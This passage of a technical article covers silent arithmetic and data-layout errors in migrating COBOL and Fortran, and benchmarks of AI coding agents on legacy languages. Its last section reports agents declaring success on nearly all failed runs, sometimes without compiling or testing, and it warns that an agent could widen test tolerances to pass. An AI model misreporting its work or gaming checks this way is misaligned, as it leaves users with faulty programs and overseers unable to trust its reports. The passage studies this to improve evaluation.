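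The sign half-byte causes a different problem when a program copies a whole record at once, because the program doesn't convert the bytes. In an example from Broadcom, +999 ends in C in a signed field and in F in an unsigned one. The two numbers are equal but their bytes differ, so a database that compares keys byte by byte would not match them, and the user would see a message that no such customer exists.

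*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a test of coding agents by the agent company Factory, lists wrong PICTURE clauses and errors in packed fields among the COBOL bugs that leave output looking correct. In one payroll task, an agent deducted $275 for health cover instead of $125.

### One day's interest

When a COBOL calculation produces more decimal places than the result field can hold, the program drops the extra digits unless the programmer has written ROUNDED. According to IBM's manual, ROUNDED raises the last digit kept by one if the first digit dropped is 5 or more. Fujitsu's *ROUNDED Phrase* also gives truncation as the default.

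Consider a savings account with $1,000.00 at 7.25% a year. One day's interest is 1,000 × 0.0725 / 365, or about $0.1986.

```cobol
01  BALANCE   PIC S9(7)V99  COMP-3  VALUE 1000.00.
01  RATE      PIC S9V9(4)   COMP-3  VALUE 0.0725.
01  INTEREST  PIC S9(5)V99  COMP-3.

COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * RATE / 365           *> 0.19
COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED = BALANCE * RATE / 365   *> 0.20
```

The difference is one cent. For a bank with ten million such accounts it is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

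The unrounded interest on all the accounts is $1,986,301. With truncation, the bank pays $1,900,000, which is $86,301 too little. With rounding, it pays $2,000,000, which is $13,699 too much. Real accounts have varied balances, so rounding errors would mostly cancel out, but truncation errors would add up because they all favor the bank. They would average about half a cent per account, or roughly $50,000 a day across ten million accounts. A bank can avoid most of the error by keeping more decimal places until it pays the interest.

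Suppose the bank's program has always truncated, and an agent translates it into Java. This is a plausible result:

```java
BigDecimal interest = balance.multiply(rate)
    .divide(new BigDecimal("365"), 2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP);   // 0.20
```

BigDecimal is Java's exact decimal type and the right choice for money. HALF_UP is the rounding that people learn at school. A Java programmer would probably approve this line, and it would be a good line in a new program. It is wrong here because of a word that the COBOL does not contain. The faithful version differs only in the rounding mode:

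```java
BigDecimal interest = balance.multiply(rate)
    .divide(new BigDecimal("365"), 2, RoundingMode.DOWN);      // 0.19
```

Other rounding modes can mislead because they match COBOL on some values. FLOOR also gives 0.19 here, but on an overdrawn account it turns −0.1986 into −0.20, where COBOL gives −0.19. HALF_EVEN, often called banker's rounding, sounds equivalent to ROUNDED, but it turns 0.125 into 0.12, where COBOL gives 0.13. Even the faithful version differs from the original in one way: the COBOL field drops the high-order digits of any value above 99,999.99, while a BigDecimal keeps them. One day's interest on a savings account will seldom be that large, but a running total might be.

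Tidying the arithmetic is also risky. If the old program stores the daily rate of 0.00019863 in a field with four decimal places before calculating the interest, the field holds 0.0001 and the interest comes to $0.10. An agent that merges the two steps into one formula will raise the interest to $0.19. IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision* explains that the precision within a single formula also depends on another compiler setting.

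Instructions to the model may not cover all this. Microsoft's *How We Use AI Agents for COBOL Migration and Mainframe Modernization* (2025) describes a migration tool that Microsoft engineers built with Bankdata, which runs technology for eight Danish banks. The published conversion prompts tell the model to choose "appropriate Java data types" and apply modern Java practices, but do not mention rounding or field sizes. A good model may well preserve truncation anyway, but the instruction to write modern Java could make that less likely.

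### Two layouts for the same memory

This example of REDEFINES, the COBOL clause that gives memory a second layout, adapts one in IBM's manual:

```cobol
05  HALF-MONTH-PAY                      PIC 9999V99.
05  WEEK-PAY  REDEFINES HALF-MONTH-PAY  PIC 999V999.

MOVE 1850.00 TO HALF-MONTH-PAY     *> WEEK-PAY is now 185.000
```

Both fields contain the same six digits, 185000, and the digits don't show which layout applies. Another field usually determines that, such as a code for how often the employee is paid, and every program that reads the record has to check it. A program that skips the check can pay someone $185.00 instead of $1,850.00.

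A translator who turns the two fields into separate Java variables causes the opposite problem. Changing one no longer changes the other, so code that writes through one layout and reads through the other will get an old value.

The two layouts can also use different number formats. In another of IBM's examples, a field holds the number 8 as the characters "08", and a second layout reads the same two bytes as a binary number. Adding the first field to a total adds 8, but adding the second adds −3,848. This happens because the mainframe's character codes for "0" and "8" are F0 and F8 in hexadecimal. On a computer that uses ASCII, the codes are 30 and 38, and the result is 12,344.

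### Paragraphs, periods and jumps

COBOL code consists of named paragraphs, which look like the functions of a modern language but have no firm end.

```cobol
CHARGE-FEE.
    MOVE 25 TO FEE.
WAIVE-FEE.
    MOVE 0 TO FEE.
```

`PERFORM CHARGE-FEE` runs the paragraph named `CHARGE-FEE` and returns, leaving a fee of 25. `GO TO CHARGE-FEE` jumps to the same paragraph but doesn't return, so the program continues into the next paragraph, which sets the fee to 0. If an agent turns each paragraph into a Java method, the PERFORM will work as before, but the GO TO will become a call that returns before the fee is reset, and customers who used to pay nothing will be charged 25.

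Falling through also makes it risky to add code. `PERFORM A THRU C` runs every paragraph from A to C in the order they appear in the file. A new paragraph anywhere between them becomes part of that sequence, even if the agent put it there only for convenience.

A misplaced period can do as much damage:

```cobol
IF BALANCE < 0
    MOVE "Y" TO OVERDRAWN.
    ADD 25 TO FEES.
```

In COBOL, a period ends every unfinished statement before it, so the IF ends after the second line and every customer pays the $25. The indentation makes the charge look conditional, and in Python it would be, because indentation there determines which statements belong to the IF.

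The ALTER statement changes the destination of a GO TO while the program is running, so the source code no longer shows where the GO TO leads. IBM discourages its use, and its compiler flags it in 64-bit programs, but ALTER remains legal in older ones. Microsoft's engineers wanted their agents to replace GO TO with loops and methods. This produces better Java, but the agent must first work out every route through the old code, including those that depend on ALTER or on falling through.

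A single COBOL statement can perform steps in an order that affects the result but isn't obvious from the code. IBM's *MOVE statement* gives the example `MOVE A(B) TO B, C(B)`, which copies an item from table A into B, then into table C at the position given by the new value of B. If B is 2 and the second item of A is 5, the program puts 5 into B and then stores it at position 5 of C, not position 2.

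### Character codes and sort order

IBM mainframes normally use a character code called EBCDIC, while most other computers use ASCII or codes that extend it. In EBCDIC, lowercase letters come first, then capitals, then digits. ASCII puts these three groups in the reverse order.

```cobol
IF FIRST-CHAR > "Z"
    PERFORM NUMBERED-ACCOUNT
END-IF
```

For an account that starts with 7, this condition is true on the mainframe and false on an ASCII machine, so the same source code takes a different branch on each.

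Batch jobs depend on sort order even more. A common design reads a file of accounts and a file of payments, both sorted by account number, and moves forward in whichever file has the lower number until the two match. If a mainframe sorted the files in EBCDIC order but the new program compares account numbers in ASCII order, it can skip a matching account and report the payment as unmatched. Test data may not reveal this, because digits sort in the same order in both encodings and the fault appears only when some account numbers contain letters.

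### Fortran's defaults

Fortran has its own silent errors, and the oldest comes from variable names. Unless the programmer declares otherwise, a variable whose name starts with a letter from I to N holds whole numbers, and any other variable holds real numbers, which can have fractional parts.

```fortran
      INTEREST = 1000.0 * 0.0725 / 365.0
      PRINT *, INTEREST            ! prints 0
```

Fortran treats an undeclared variable as an integer if its name starts with any letter from I to N. If a program stores daily interest of less than a dollar in an undeclared variable called `INTEREST`, Fortran discards the fraction and the customer earns nothing. Calling the variable `DAILYINT` would give the right answer. Automatic typing also hides spelling mistakes, because a misspelled name creates a new variable instead of an error. Older Fortran also ignores spaces. `DO 10 I = 1, 10` starts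 a loop that runs ten times, but if someone types a period instead of the comma, `DO 10 I = 1.10` creates a variable called `DO10I` and sets it to 1.10, and the body of the loop runs once. The line `IMPLICIT NONE` switches off automatic typing and turns these mistakes into compiler errors, but much old code lacks it. An agent can add it, but must then declare every variable with the type it already had.

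Fortran routines can share data through a COMMON block, a named area of memory. Each routine chooses its own names for the variables in the block, and Fortran matches the variables by position.

```fortran
      SUBROUTINE SETUP
      COMMON /TANK/ PRESS, TEMP
      PRESS = 2.0
      TEMP = 300.0
      END

      SUBROUTINE REPORT
      COMMON /TANK/ TEMP, PRESS
      PRINT *, TEMP                ! prints 2.0
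      END
```

Both routines are legal, and each looks correct on its own. In a large program they may be in different files, so an agent that adds a variable to the middle of one list has to find and change every other copy.

Tables of numbers cause trouble in translation between Fortran and C or C++ because Fortran stores a table column by column, while C and C++ store their built-in arrays row by row.

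```fortran
      REAL A(2,3)
      READ *, A                    ! input: 1 2 3 4 5 6
      PRINT *, A(1,2)              ! prints 3.0
```

A C++ program that fills a table of two rows and three columns from the same input in memory order will have 2 in that position. Tchourakov and colleagues list array order among the reasons that translating Fortran to C++ takes more than a change of grammar. With a square table, the mistake swaps rows and columns but leaves the dimensions intact. If the test data is symmetric, like a table of distances between cities, the output will be correct and the fault will stay hidden until somebody uses asymmetric data.

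### Results that differ without being wrong

Scientific programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations affects the result.

```fortran
      A = 1.0E8
      B = -1.0E8
      C = 1.0
      PRINT *, (A + B) + C         ! prints 1.0
      PRINT *, A + (B + C)         ! prints 0.0
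```

Neighboring single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so −100 million plus 1 rounds back to −100 million.

The Fortran standard requires compilers to respect parentheses, but it lets them evaluate a plain `A + B + C` in any mathematically equivalent order. A newer compiler, a higher optimization setting or a sum divided among several processors can all change the last digits of the result. Moving to a new platform can change them too. IBM's COBOL stores floating-point numbers in its own hexadecimal format, according to IBM's *Formats for numeric data*, while most other computers use a binary standard. An upgrade on the same platform can also alter the final digit. IBM reported that newer versions of its COBOL runtime round certain floating-point values at 33 decimal places instead of 31.

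A correct migration of a Fortran program may therefore fail to match the old output exactly, and a test that demands identical digits will raise false alarms. Engineers instead accept a new result if

|new − old| ≤ *a* + *r* × |old|.

Here *r* is the relative tolerance, the difference allowed as a fraction of the old value, and *a* is a small absolute tolerance for values close to zero, where *r* alone would allow almost no difference.

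The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes and smaller than any difference that matters to the people who use the results. For simple calculations, the lower limit can be calculated. When a program adds *n* positive numbers, rounding can shift the total by a fraction of at most about (*n* − 1)*u*, where *u* is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Adding the numbers in two different orders can produce errors in opposite directions, so the two totals can differ by about twice that fraction. For a million numbers, that is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, though the actual difference is usually far smaller because many rounding errors cancel. No such simple limit holds when positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, as they do in the example above.

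For a program too complicated to analyze, engineers can run the old version with several compilers and optimization settings and measure how much its output varies. A tolerance slightly above that variation is better than the loosest one that users would accept. Suppose a new program uses 9.81 for the acceleration of gravity where the old one used 9.80665. Results proportional to that constant will differ by 0.03%. A tolerance of 0.1% would miss the difference, but one part in a billion would catch it. Engineers should set the tolerance before they see the comparison, because an agent told to make the tests pass could widen it.

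Sometimes no numerical tolerance can separate correct results from wrong ones. In a long weather simulation, tiny differences grow until two correct runs predict different weather for the same day, so scientists compare averages and other statistics across many runs.

A parity test runs the old and new programs on the same input and compares their outputs. For money stored as packed decimal, testers can require the outputs to match to the cent, because fixed-point decimal arithmetic gives the same digits every time under the same rules and compiler settings. If the test allowed a difference of one cent per account, the faulty Java translation would pass on all ten million accounts.

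### The missing intention

Compilers accept the code in all these examples because it follows the rules of the language. The programs don't crash because each wrong result is a valid value of the expected type and size. Options such as NUMCHECK and IMPLICIT NONE catch some mistakes, but they can check only the code and the data, not what the program was meant to do.

Nobody can call a result wrong without knowing what the program was supposed to do. The rule that turns 1234 into 234 by mistake also turns 2026 into 26 when a programmer wants a two-digit year. The interest program may lack ROUNDED because of bank policy or because a programmer forgot it decades ago. The account terms or an employee who remembers the decision might settle the question.

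If the programmer forgot, $0.20 is the correct interest and the first Java translation is better by accident. The migration still failed, because it changed what the bank pays its customers without anyone deciding to.

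## What tests of coding agents on old languages have measured

Most of the evidence on how often AI models make such mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests to check the answers. When the first public COBOL benchmark appeared in 2024, the best general model solved fewer than one problem in ten. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.9% for COBOL migration. Models improved a great deal in between, but the tests changed too, and the two scores may not be measures of the same thing.

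### Short exercises in COBOL

Gabriel Gordon-Hall of Bloop AI announced the 2024 benchmark, COBOLEval, in *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*. It has 146 problems, which COBOLAssist later used too. Bloop converted them from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises. In one problem, the program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Each problem has about six test cases, and a solution counts only if it passes all of them.

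In the conversion, each Python function became a COBOL subprogram, which exchanges data with the program that calls it through a shared block of fields. Lists became tables of 100 items, and whole numbers became ten-digit fields. A COBOL program must declare all its working fields before the shared block and the logic, so a model writing from top to bottom must declare them before it has seen the inputs. Bloop offered two ways around this. The prompt can present the sections in the wrong order and the harness can rearrange them afterwards, or the model can write the logic first and then fill in the declarations above it.

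| Model | Compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 | 47.9% | 8.9% |
| CodeLlama, largest version | 78.8% | 2.1% |
| Bloop's own model, largest version | 74.0% | 10.3% |

GPT-4 had solved 67% of the Python originals. The announcement's text gives its COBOL score as 10.27%, but the accompanying table lists that as the score of Bloop's own model. The lower figure for GPT-4, 13 of 146 problems (8.9%), fits the announcement's claim that Bloop's model did better.

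Some of GPT-4's mistakes were elementary. In one program it wrote `I MOD 2` to get a remainder, which the compiler rejected because COBOL requires the word FUNCTION before MOD. The largest version of CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, wrote programs that compiled almost four-fifths of the time, but only about one in 40 of the programs that compiled was correct.

These models are long out of date, and the exercises have little in common with a bank's COBOL. They use no copybooks or record files, and Bloop converted Python's fractional numbers to binary floating point instead of packed decimal. A model could solve every problem without deciding whether to round an amount to the nearest cent.

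### A model trained for COBOL

*COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, April 2026) reports the effect of fine-tuning two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on material from three sources.

The first source was public COBOL from GitHub. After the researchers removed duplicates and very short or very long files, 40,829 remained. Many did not compile, often because a copybook was missing or the dialect was wrong. GPT-4o tried to repair those, using up to three rounds of error messages from the GnuCOBOL compiler. This left 31,492 working files containing 38.4 million tokens. StarCoder2, a general coding model, was trained on more than 3 trillion tokens of code, over 80,000 times as much.

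To get more training data, the researchers had GPT-4o translate public Java programs into COBOL, which produced 279,536 pairs that compiled. A model scored how well each COBOL program matched its Java original, and 225,987 pairs passed. GPT-4o also translated the COBOL back into Java, and the researchers dropped pairs whose two Java versions differed too much. The rest of the training data came from textbooks, tutorials and technical websites.

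None of these filters compared the output of a COBOL program with that of its Java original, so a translation that dropped a digit or rounded the wrong way could enter the training data if it compiled and looked similar to the original. GPT-4o's repairs to the public files were checked even less, since Dau and colleagues accepted any repaired program that compiled. The method should therefore teach grammar much better than it teaches the program behavior where mistakes cause silent errors.

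The results are consistent with that. Dau and colleagues used COBOLEval, another set of COBOL problems called COBOLCodeBench, and a translation benchmark they built from HumanEval. The table gives the best COBOL-Coder result on each test.

| Test | Compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| COBOLEval | 74.0% | 49.3% |
| COBOLCodeBench | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Java to COBOL | 72.0% | 34.9% |
| COBOL to Java | 97.9% | 83.9% |

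GPT-4o's pass rate on COBOLEval was 16.4%, so COBOL-Coder, a small model with the right training, did three times as well as a large general one. Experienced COBOL developers also ranked COBOL-Coder's work above that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on every translation from Java to COBOL, and first or joint first on most of the tasks that required new COBOL. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how COBOL-Coder would compare with current models.

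COBOL-Coder was more than twice as successful at translating COBOL into Java as at translating Java into COBOL, and much larger general models were slightly better than it at producing Java. Organizations that want to leave COBOL need the easier direction, but those that want to keep it and maintain it with agents need the harder skill of writing COBOL.

COBOLEval scores also depend heavily on how the testers ask for code. Dau and colleagues reported that none of the programs CodeLlama wrote for this benchmark compiled, while Bloop had reported that 79% compiled for the largest version of the model and 13% and 25% for two smaller ones. The teams may have used different versions, but a likelier explanation is that Bloop's harness did not require the model to put its declarations in the right place. Two teams' scores on the same benchmark can therefore be incomparable.

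### Whole tasks with hidden tests

Legacy-Bench, which Tchourakov and colleagues at Factory released in April 2026, is much closer to real maintenance. Of its hundreds of tasks, 46% are in COBOL and 32% are in Java 7, a 2011 version of Java that many companies still run. The rest are in BASIC, Fortran, assembly language and C89, an early standard version of C. An agent gets written instructions and an isolated copy of the code and data, where it can compile and run programs. When it stops, the testers run hidden tests on its work.

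In one task, the agent has to debug four COBOL modules and write a fifth for a program that settles charges between railroads that use each other's freight cars. The program reads records in EBCDIC with daily rates in packed decimal, applies an industry rulebook to determine which railroad was responsible for a car in each of 24 hours, and writes three output files with records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes. Output that is missing even one byte fails the tests, because it can be useless to the next program.

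The 12 combinations of model and harness solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. Factory sells one of the harnesses, Droid.

| Model | With Droid | With another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.5% | 39.4% (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.7% | 40.1% (Codex CLI) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7% | 36.0% (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 33.0% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5 | 32.2% | |
| Composer 2 | | 31.0% (Cursor) |
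| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.9% | |

The Droid harness beat the model maker's own harness in all four direct comparisons, but by only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Part of its lead over Gemini CLI came from a bug that made Gemini CLI reject valid commands and fail at least two tasks. The choice of model made far more difference, as the best and worst models were almost 26 points apart when all of them ran in Droid.

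COBOL was the hardest large category, with a best score of 34.8%, from GPT-5.3 Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 matched that model on Java 7, at 54.2%, but solved only 18.1% of the COBOL tasks. Of the 44 tasks that no agent solved, 31 (70%) were in COBOL, which makes up 46% of the benchmark. The write-up also describes the agents' ability to repair and write COBOL as "near zero". That description is hard to reconcile with a score of 34.8% and may refer to the weaker models.

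Success rates also varied by task. Agents succeeded about twice as often at repairing code as at writing new code, and about twice as often at writing new code as at migration. Repairs went best in Java 7, where a program stops with an error message when something goes wrong. In COBOL, the agent often had no such signal. Across the benchmark, agents reported success at the end of nearly all failed runs.

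Agents could often migrate Fortran to C++, with a best score of 67%, but they rarely managed to migrate COBOL to Java. Tchourakov and colleagues think the difficulty of a migration depends more on the target language than the source, because agents write C++ well and could check their results in it. But agents also write Java well, so the source language must matter a good deal too. COBOL's fixed-size decimal fields and overlapping record layouts have no direct counterpart in Java, while much of Fortran's arithmetic has one in C++. The Fortran result is also uncertain, because Fortran makes up only 5% of the tasks and only some of those are migrations.

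Cosine's *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages*, from March 2026, found similar difficulty but a different best model. Cosine, which also sells coding agents, tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Devstral on about 200 tasks in four languages: COBOL, ABAP (used to adapt SAP's business software), Verilog (used to design chips) and Rust (a modern language with much less public code than Python). No model passed more than half of the tasks overall, and pass rates in ABAP and Verilog were around 20% to 30%.

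Kimi K2.5 was the best of the three models at COBOL in Cosine's test, but it came last overall on Legacy-Bench, far behind GPT-5.4. Chance could explain some of this difference. If Cosine divided its tasks evenly, each language had about 50, and a score of 30% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The tests also differed. Cosine included code completion, in which a model continues a partly written program, and it tested how the code behaved only "where possible". A model that does well at finishing COBOL programs could still do badly at repairing a multi-module application. An organization choosing a model would do better to test the candidates on its own code than to rely on either ranking.

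A single task can be even more misleading. Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work, includes one COBOL modernization task, which GPT-5.5 completed in all five attempts. But a model with a true success rate of only 55% would also do this in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts.

### OpenAI's October evaluations

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on October 19, 2026, introduced two tests. OpenAI built them after developers and business customers complained that coding models often struggled with such languages.

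The first test, MultiLangBench, requires a model to write a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. SQLite is a small database that runs inside phones, browsers and many other programs. This is a bigger job than a COBOLEval exercise because the engine must interpret a query, find the right rows in its tables and return the answer SQLite would give.

GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on MultiLangBench, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.8%. The score is the average percentage of tests that the engines passed, not the percentage of engines that were correct (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*).

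An average over 20 languages can also hide a complete failure in one of them. If each language has equal weight, a model that scores 92% in 19 languages and zero in the twentieth averages 87.4%. A bank that wants to use a model on COBOL needs the COBOL score, which could be well above or below the average.

Even so, the improvement on MultiLangBench, about 61 points, was much larger than the difference between the same two models on ordinary programming. On DeepSWE, a general coding benchmark with 113 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications. On a recent version of the command-line tasks, Astra scored 57.7% and Sol 37.3%.

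OpenAI's work on rare languages may account for much of that, but the task itself probably exaggerates the improvement. A database engine that can't interpret a simple query will fail nearly every test, however good the rest of its code is, so a model that gets slightly better at finishing the essential parts could gain many points at once. Getting better at long projects would have a similar effect. Comparing the two models' Python engines with their COBOL engines would help separate these explanations.

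The second test is closer to what banks want. Models had to migrate existing COBOL programs to five other languages without changing what the programs do. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9%.

COBOL-Coder's result for translating COBOL into Java was also 97.9%, but that was the share of programs that compiled. The share that passed the tests was 14 points lower. OpenAI's test checks whether a migration preserves a program's behavior, so its figure should be a stronger result than a compile rate. How strong depends on which inputs the testers used and whether the figure counts whole programs or, like the MultiLangBench score, individual tests. If the testers ran the old and new programs only on ordinary records, a migration could pass and still mishandle a negative balance.

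Models scored much lower on an outside test of migration, Vals AI's *Code Migration*, which measures how well they can reimplement working programs in another language. On October 29, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. The test covers migration in general and does not check OpenAI's COBOL result. But the lower scores suggest that OpenAI's 97.9% partly reflects the programs and tests it chose, and the small gaps between models suggest that no company had a clear lead at migration. Vals AI has since changed the harness and revised the tests, so new scores will not be comparable with these.

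### Why April and October look so different

In April, the best agent on Legacy-Bench solved about a third of the COBOL tasks, and migrations from COBOL rarely worked. Six months later, OpenAI reported near-perfect migration. Better models are part of the reason. MultiLangBench tested two models on the same tasks, and the stronger one scored more than three times as high as the weaker one, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than either of the GPT models in Legacy-Bench.

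Scoring methods also account for some of the difference. In the Legacy-Bench payroll task where an agent deducted too much for health cover, the program passed 24 of its 29 tests. Legacy-Bench counted it as a failure, but MultiLangBench's method would have scored it 83%. An agent that wrote only programs like this would score zero under the first method and 83% under the second, though nobody could use any of them to run a payroll.

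The tasks also differ in what the agent has to find out. SQLite has public source code and very detailed documentation, and models have almost certainly seen both in training, so the challenge in MultiLangBench is to express a familiar design in an unfamiliar language. In the railroad task, the agent had to work out unfamiliar rules from a specification and faulty COBOL, then get every byte of the output right.

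A database engine is also easier to check, because SQLite can serve as an oracle, a source of correct answers. A tester can give both engines the same query and compare the results. In a migration, the old program can serve as the oracle if it still runs. A repair usually has no oracle, because the old program's output is what is wrong. Even so, agents did better at repair than at migration on Legacy-Bench, probably because a repair may change only a few lines, while a migration has to reproduce everything the program does.

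The two companies also have different commercial interests. Factory sells a harness and gains from a hard test on which its harness comes first, while OpenAI sells models and gains from a test on which its newest model nearly succeeds. These interests could have affected which tasks each company thought worth including, even if both were honest.

The two sets of results don't show how much each of these reasons contributed, because no model appears in both. The results that Tchourakov and colleagues list for Legacy-Bench date from April 2026 and include no GPT-6 model. The quickest way to find out would be to run GPT-6.1 Sol on Legacy-Bench's COBOL migrations. It would probably do far better than the April models, but there is no strong reason to expect it to reach 97.9%.

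### From a percentage to a thousand programs

Suppose OpenAI's figure counts whole programs, and an organization uses the same model to migrate programs no harder than those in the test. If 2.1% of the migrated programs are faulty, an organization with 1,000 programs would have about 21 faulty ones. One with 112,500, the number the Bank of New York Mellon reported, would have about 2,360.

If a model gets each program right with probability *q* and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* programs right with probability *qⁿ*. For 1,000 programs at 97.9%, this is less than one in a billion. A chain of 30 batch programs, each of which reads the previous one's output, would have a 47% chance of containing at least one fault. To have a 95% chance of migrating all 1,000 programs without a fault, the model could get only about one program in 19,500 wrong, an error rate about 400 times lower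 than 2.1%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mishandles how COBOL truncates interest may repeat the mistake in every program that calculates interest. The expected number of faulty programs would still be 21, but one project might have three and another 200. However, an engineer who finds one repeated mistake can search for the others.

The count of faulty programs could be much higher if 97.9% is the average share of tests passed. If each program had 29 tests, as the payroll task did, a thousand programs would have 29,000 tests, and 2.1% of those, or 609, would fail. The number of faulty programs could then be anywhere from 21, if each failed all its tests, to 609, if each failed only one.

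These calculations cover only errors that the benchmark's tests detected. An organization with equally good tests would catch the same errors before the new programs went live and could ask the agent to fix them, but one with weaker tests would miss some. Some programs may also have passed the benchmark's tests despite being wrong, and the scores don't count those as failures.

Judging the agents fairly also requires comparing them with human programmers, who make mistakes in migrations too. For a human team, 21 faulty programs in 1,000 could be a good result. Legacy-Bench has scores for 12 agents but none for human programmers, so it cannot show whether a bank would be safer with a human contractor.

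### What the tests leave out

Real mainframe services are the largest omission. Legacy-Bench only approximates job scripts, CICS and IMS, an older IBM system for databases and transactions. It also compiles its COBOL with GnuCOBOL, as COBOLEval does, so an agent can pass without showing that it understands how IBM's compiler settings affect a binary field. Conditions that depend on timing are harder still to reproduce. If two cash withdrawals read the same balance before either one updates it, a faulty program can let the customer spend the money twice. A test that runs one request at a time can't detect this fault.

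Legacy-Bench also differs from production work in that an agent can compile a program and see the result at once. Tchourakov and colleagues note that on a production mainframe, the agent would have to use a restricted terminal and submit batch jobs, which requires a specialized harness. An agent that depends on dozens of quick attempts may do much worse when each one has to wait in a queue.

Legacy-Bench has no tasks in several important languages, including PL/I, RPG, Ada and MUMPS. A hospital with records in MUMPS can learn little from a COBOL score, because MUMPS has even less in common with COBOL than other business languages do. Success in 20 languages on MultiLangBench suggests the newest models can adapt to rare languages in general, but that test covers only new code.

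The benchmark programs are also easier to isolate than production code, where changing one program can break another that shares its files or copybooks. A benchmark can test for this kind of breakage only if its designers think of it and include the other program. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, says that translation is only half of the challenge and that the real test is business logic, arithmetic precision and production behavior.

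Models may also have seen some of the answers. COBOLEval and COBOL-Coder's translation benchmark both come from HumanEval, whose Python solutions have been public for years. A model that remembers a solution only has to translate it into COBOL. Factory has published just ten of Legacy-Bench's tasks, and Vals AI's benchmark is proprietary. Keeping tasks private makes memorized answers less likely, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tests.

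Most of these benchmarks test writing or changing code. Fewer test explaining it, though Kalmantic has a benchmark of 200 COBOL programs for that.

Benchmarks usually give every task the same weight. A misaligned column in a report counts as one failure, and so does an interest calculation error that underpays ten million customers.

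## Why agents report success when their code is wrong

A coding agent usually decides for itself when a task is finished. It stops when compiling and running its code shows nothing left to fix, so it can report success on wrong code if the errors don't show up in those results.

If a Java program reads past the end of an array, it stops with an exception that gives the type of error and the line number, so the agent knows where to start fixing it. If a COBOL program puts the wrong amount in a packed decimal field, it keeps running. Suppose a payroll deduction should be $125.00 but the program calculates $275.00. In a seven-digit field with two decimal places, the correct bytes are `00 12 50 0C` and the wrong ones are `00 27 50 0C`. Both are valid, plausible amounts, so the agent has no indication that the result is wrong or which line caused it.

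These are the amounts from Legacy-Bench's payroll task, where the agent's program passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests even though the error had spread into the totals. The agent moved on without knowing the right answer to any of those tests. Had it known the answers to five of them, chosen at random, there would still have been a 36% chance that its program passed all five.

### Failures that look like successes

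According to Tchourakov and colleagues, agents reported success in 97% of their failed runs across all the languages in Legacy-Bench. In most of these runs, the agents had compiled the program, run it and looked at the output, so skipping those steps explains only a few failures. Gemini CLI reported success on three tasks without compiling and testing its code, and the Droid harness, which requires agents to do both, caught those errors.

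Five kinds of mistake recurred. Small logic errors were the most common. Most of the code was right, but one wrong calculation affected every value that depended on it, as in the payroll task. Almost as often, the agent handled the usual cases and left out others. One parser recognized only five of the seven HTML entities (codes for special characters in web pages) it needed. Some programs had the right logic but the wrong output format, such as a register name printed as `0` instead of `Q0`. Less often, the output was off by one byte because a file lacked its last newline or a field was too short. Misread specifications were the rarest mistake. They were also the hardest to diagnose, because the program consistently did what the agent thought the specification required.

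A sample of correct output would let an agent catch most of the format and byte errors. The agent would have to go back through the specification item by item to find a missing case. A wrong calculation is harder to catch, because the agent needs a correct answer to compare it with, and an old system may have no test that contains one.

### What a report of success is worth

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 COBOL tasks and solves 34.8% of them, the best COBOL score on Legacy-Bench. Suppose it reports success on every task it solves and on 97% of those it fails, which is the rate across all languages. It would then report success on 980 tasks, 348 correctly and 632 wrongly, so only about 35.5% of its success reports would be true.

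More generally, if an agent solves a fraction *s* of its tasks and reports success on a fraction *f* of its failures, the share of its reported successes that are real is

*s* / (*s* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

The table applies this formula with *f* at 97%. The lowest pass rate is Claude Opus 4.6's COBOL score on Legacy-Bench, and the highest is OpenAI's October figure for COBOL migration.

| Tasks solved | Reported successes that are real | False reports of success per 1,000 tasks |
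|---|---|---|
| 18.1% | 18.6% | 794 |
| 34.8% | 35.5% | 632 |
| 50% | 50.8% | 485 |
| 80% | 80.5% | 194 |
| 97.9% | 98.0% | 20 |

At every pass rate, an agent's report of success raises the probability that its code is correct by less than one percentage point. Reports of success become more reliable as agents improve, but only because the agents fail less often. If an agent with a 34.8% pass rate reported success on half of its failures instead of 97% of them, about 52% of its reported successes would be real, without any improvement in its code.

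Newer agents report more of their failures. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 long projects in nine languages, none of them COBOL. Each project had 5 to 15 steps, and each step built on the agent's earlier code. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway. Lack of time explains little of this, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

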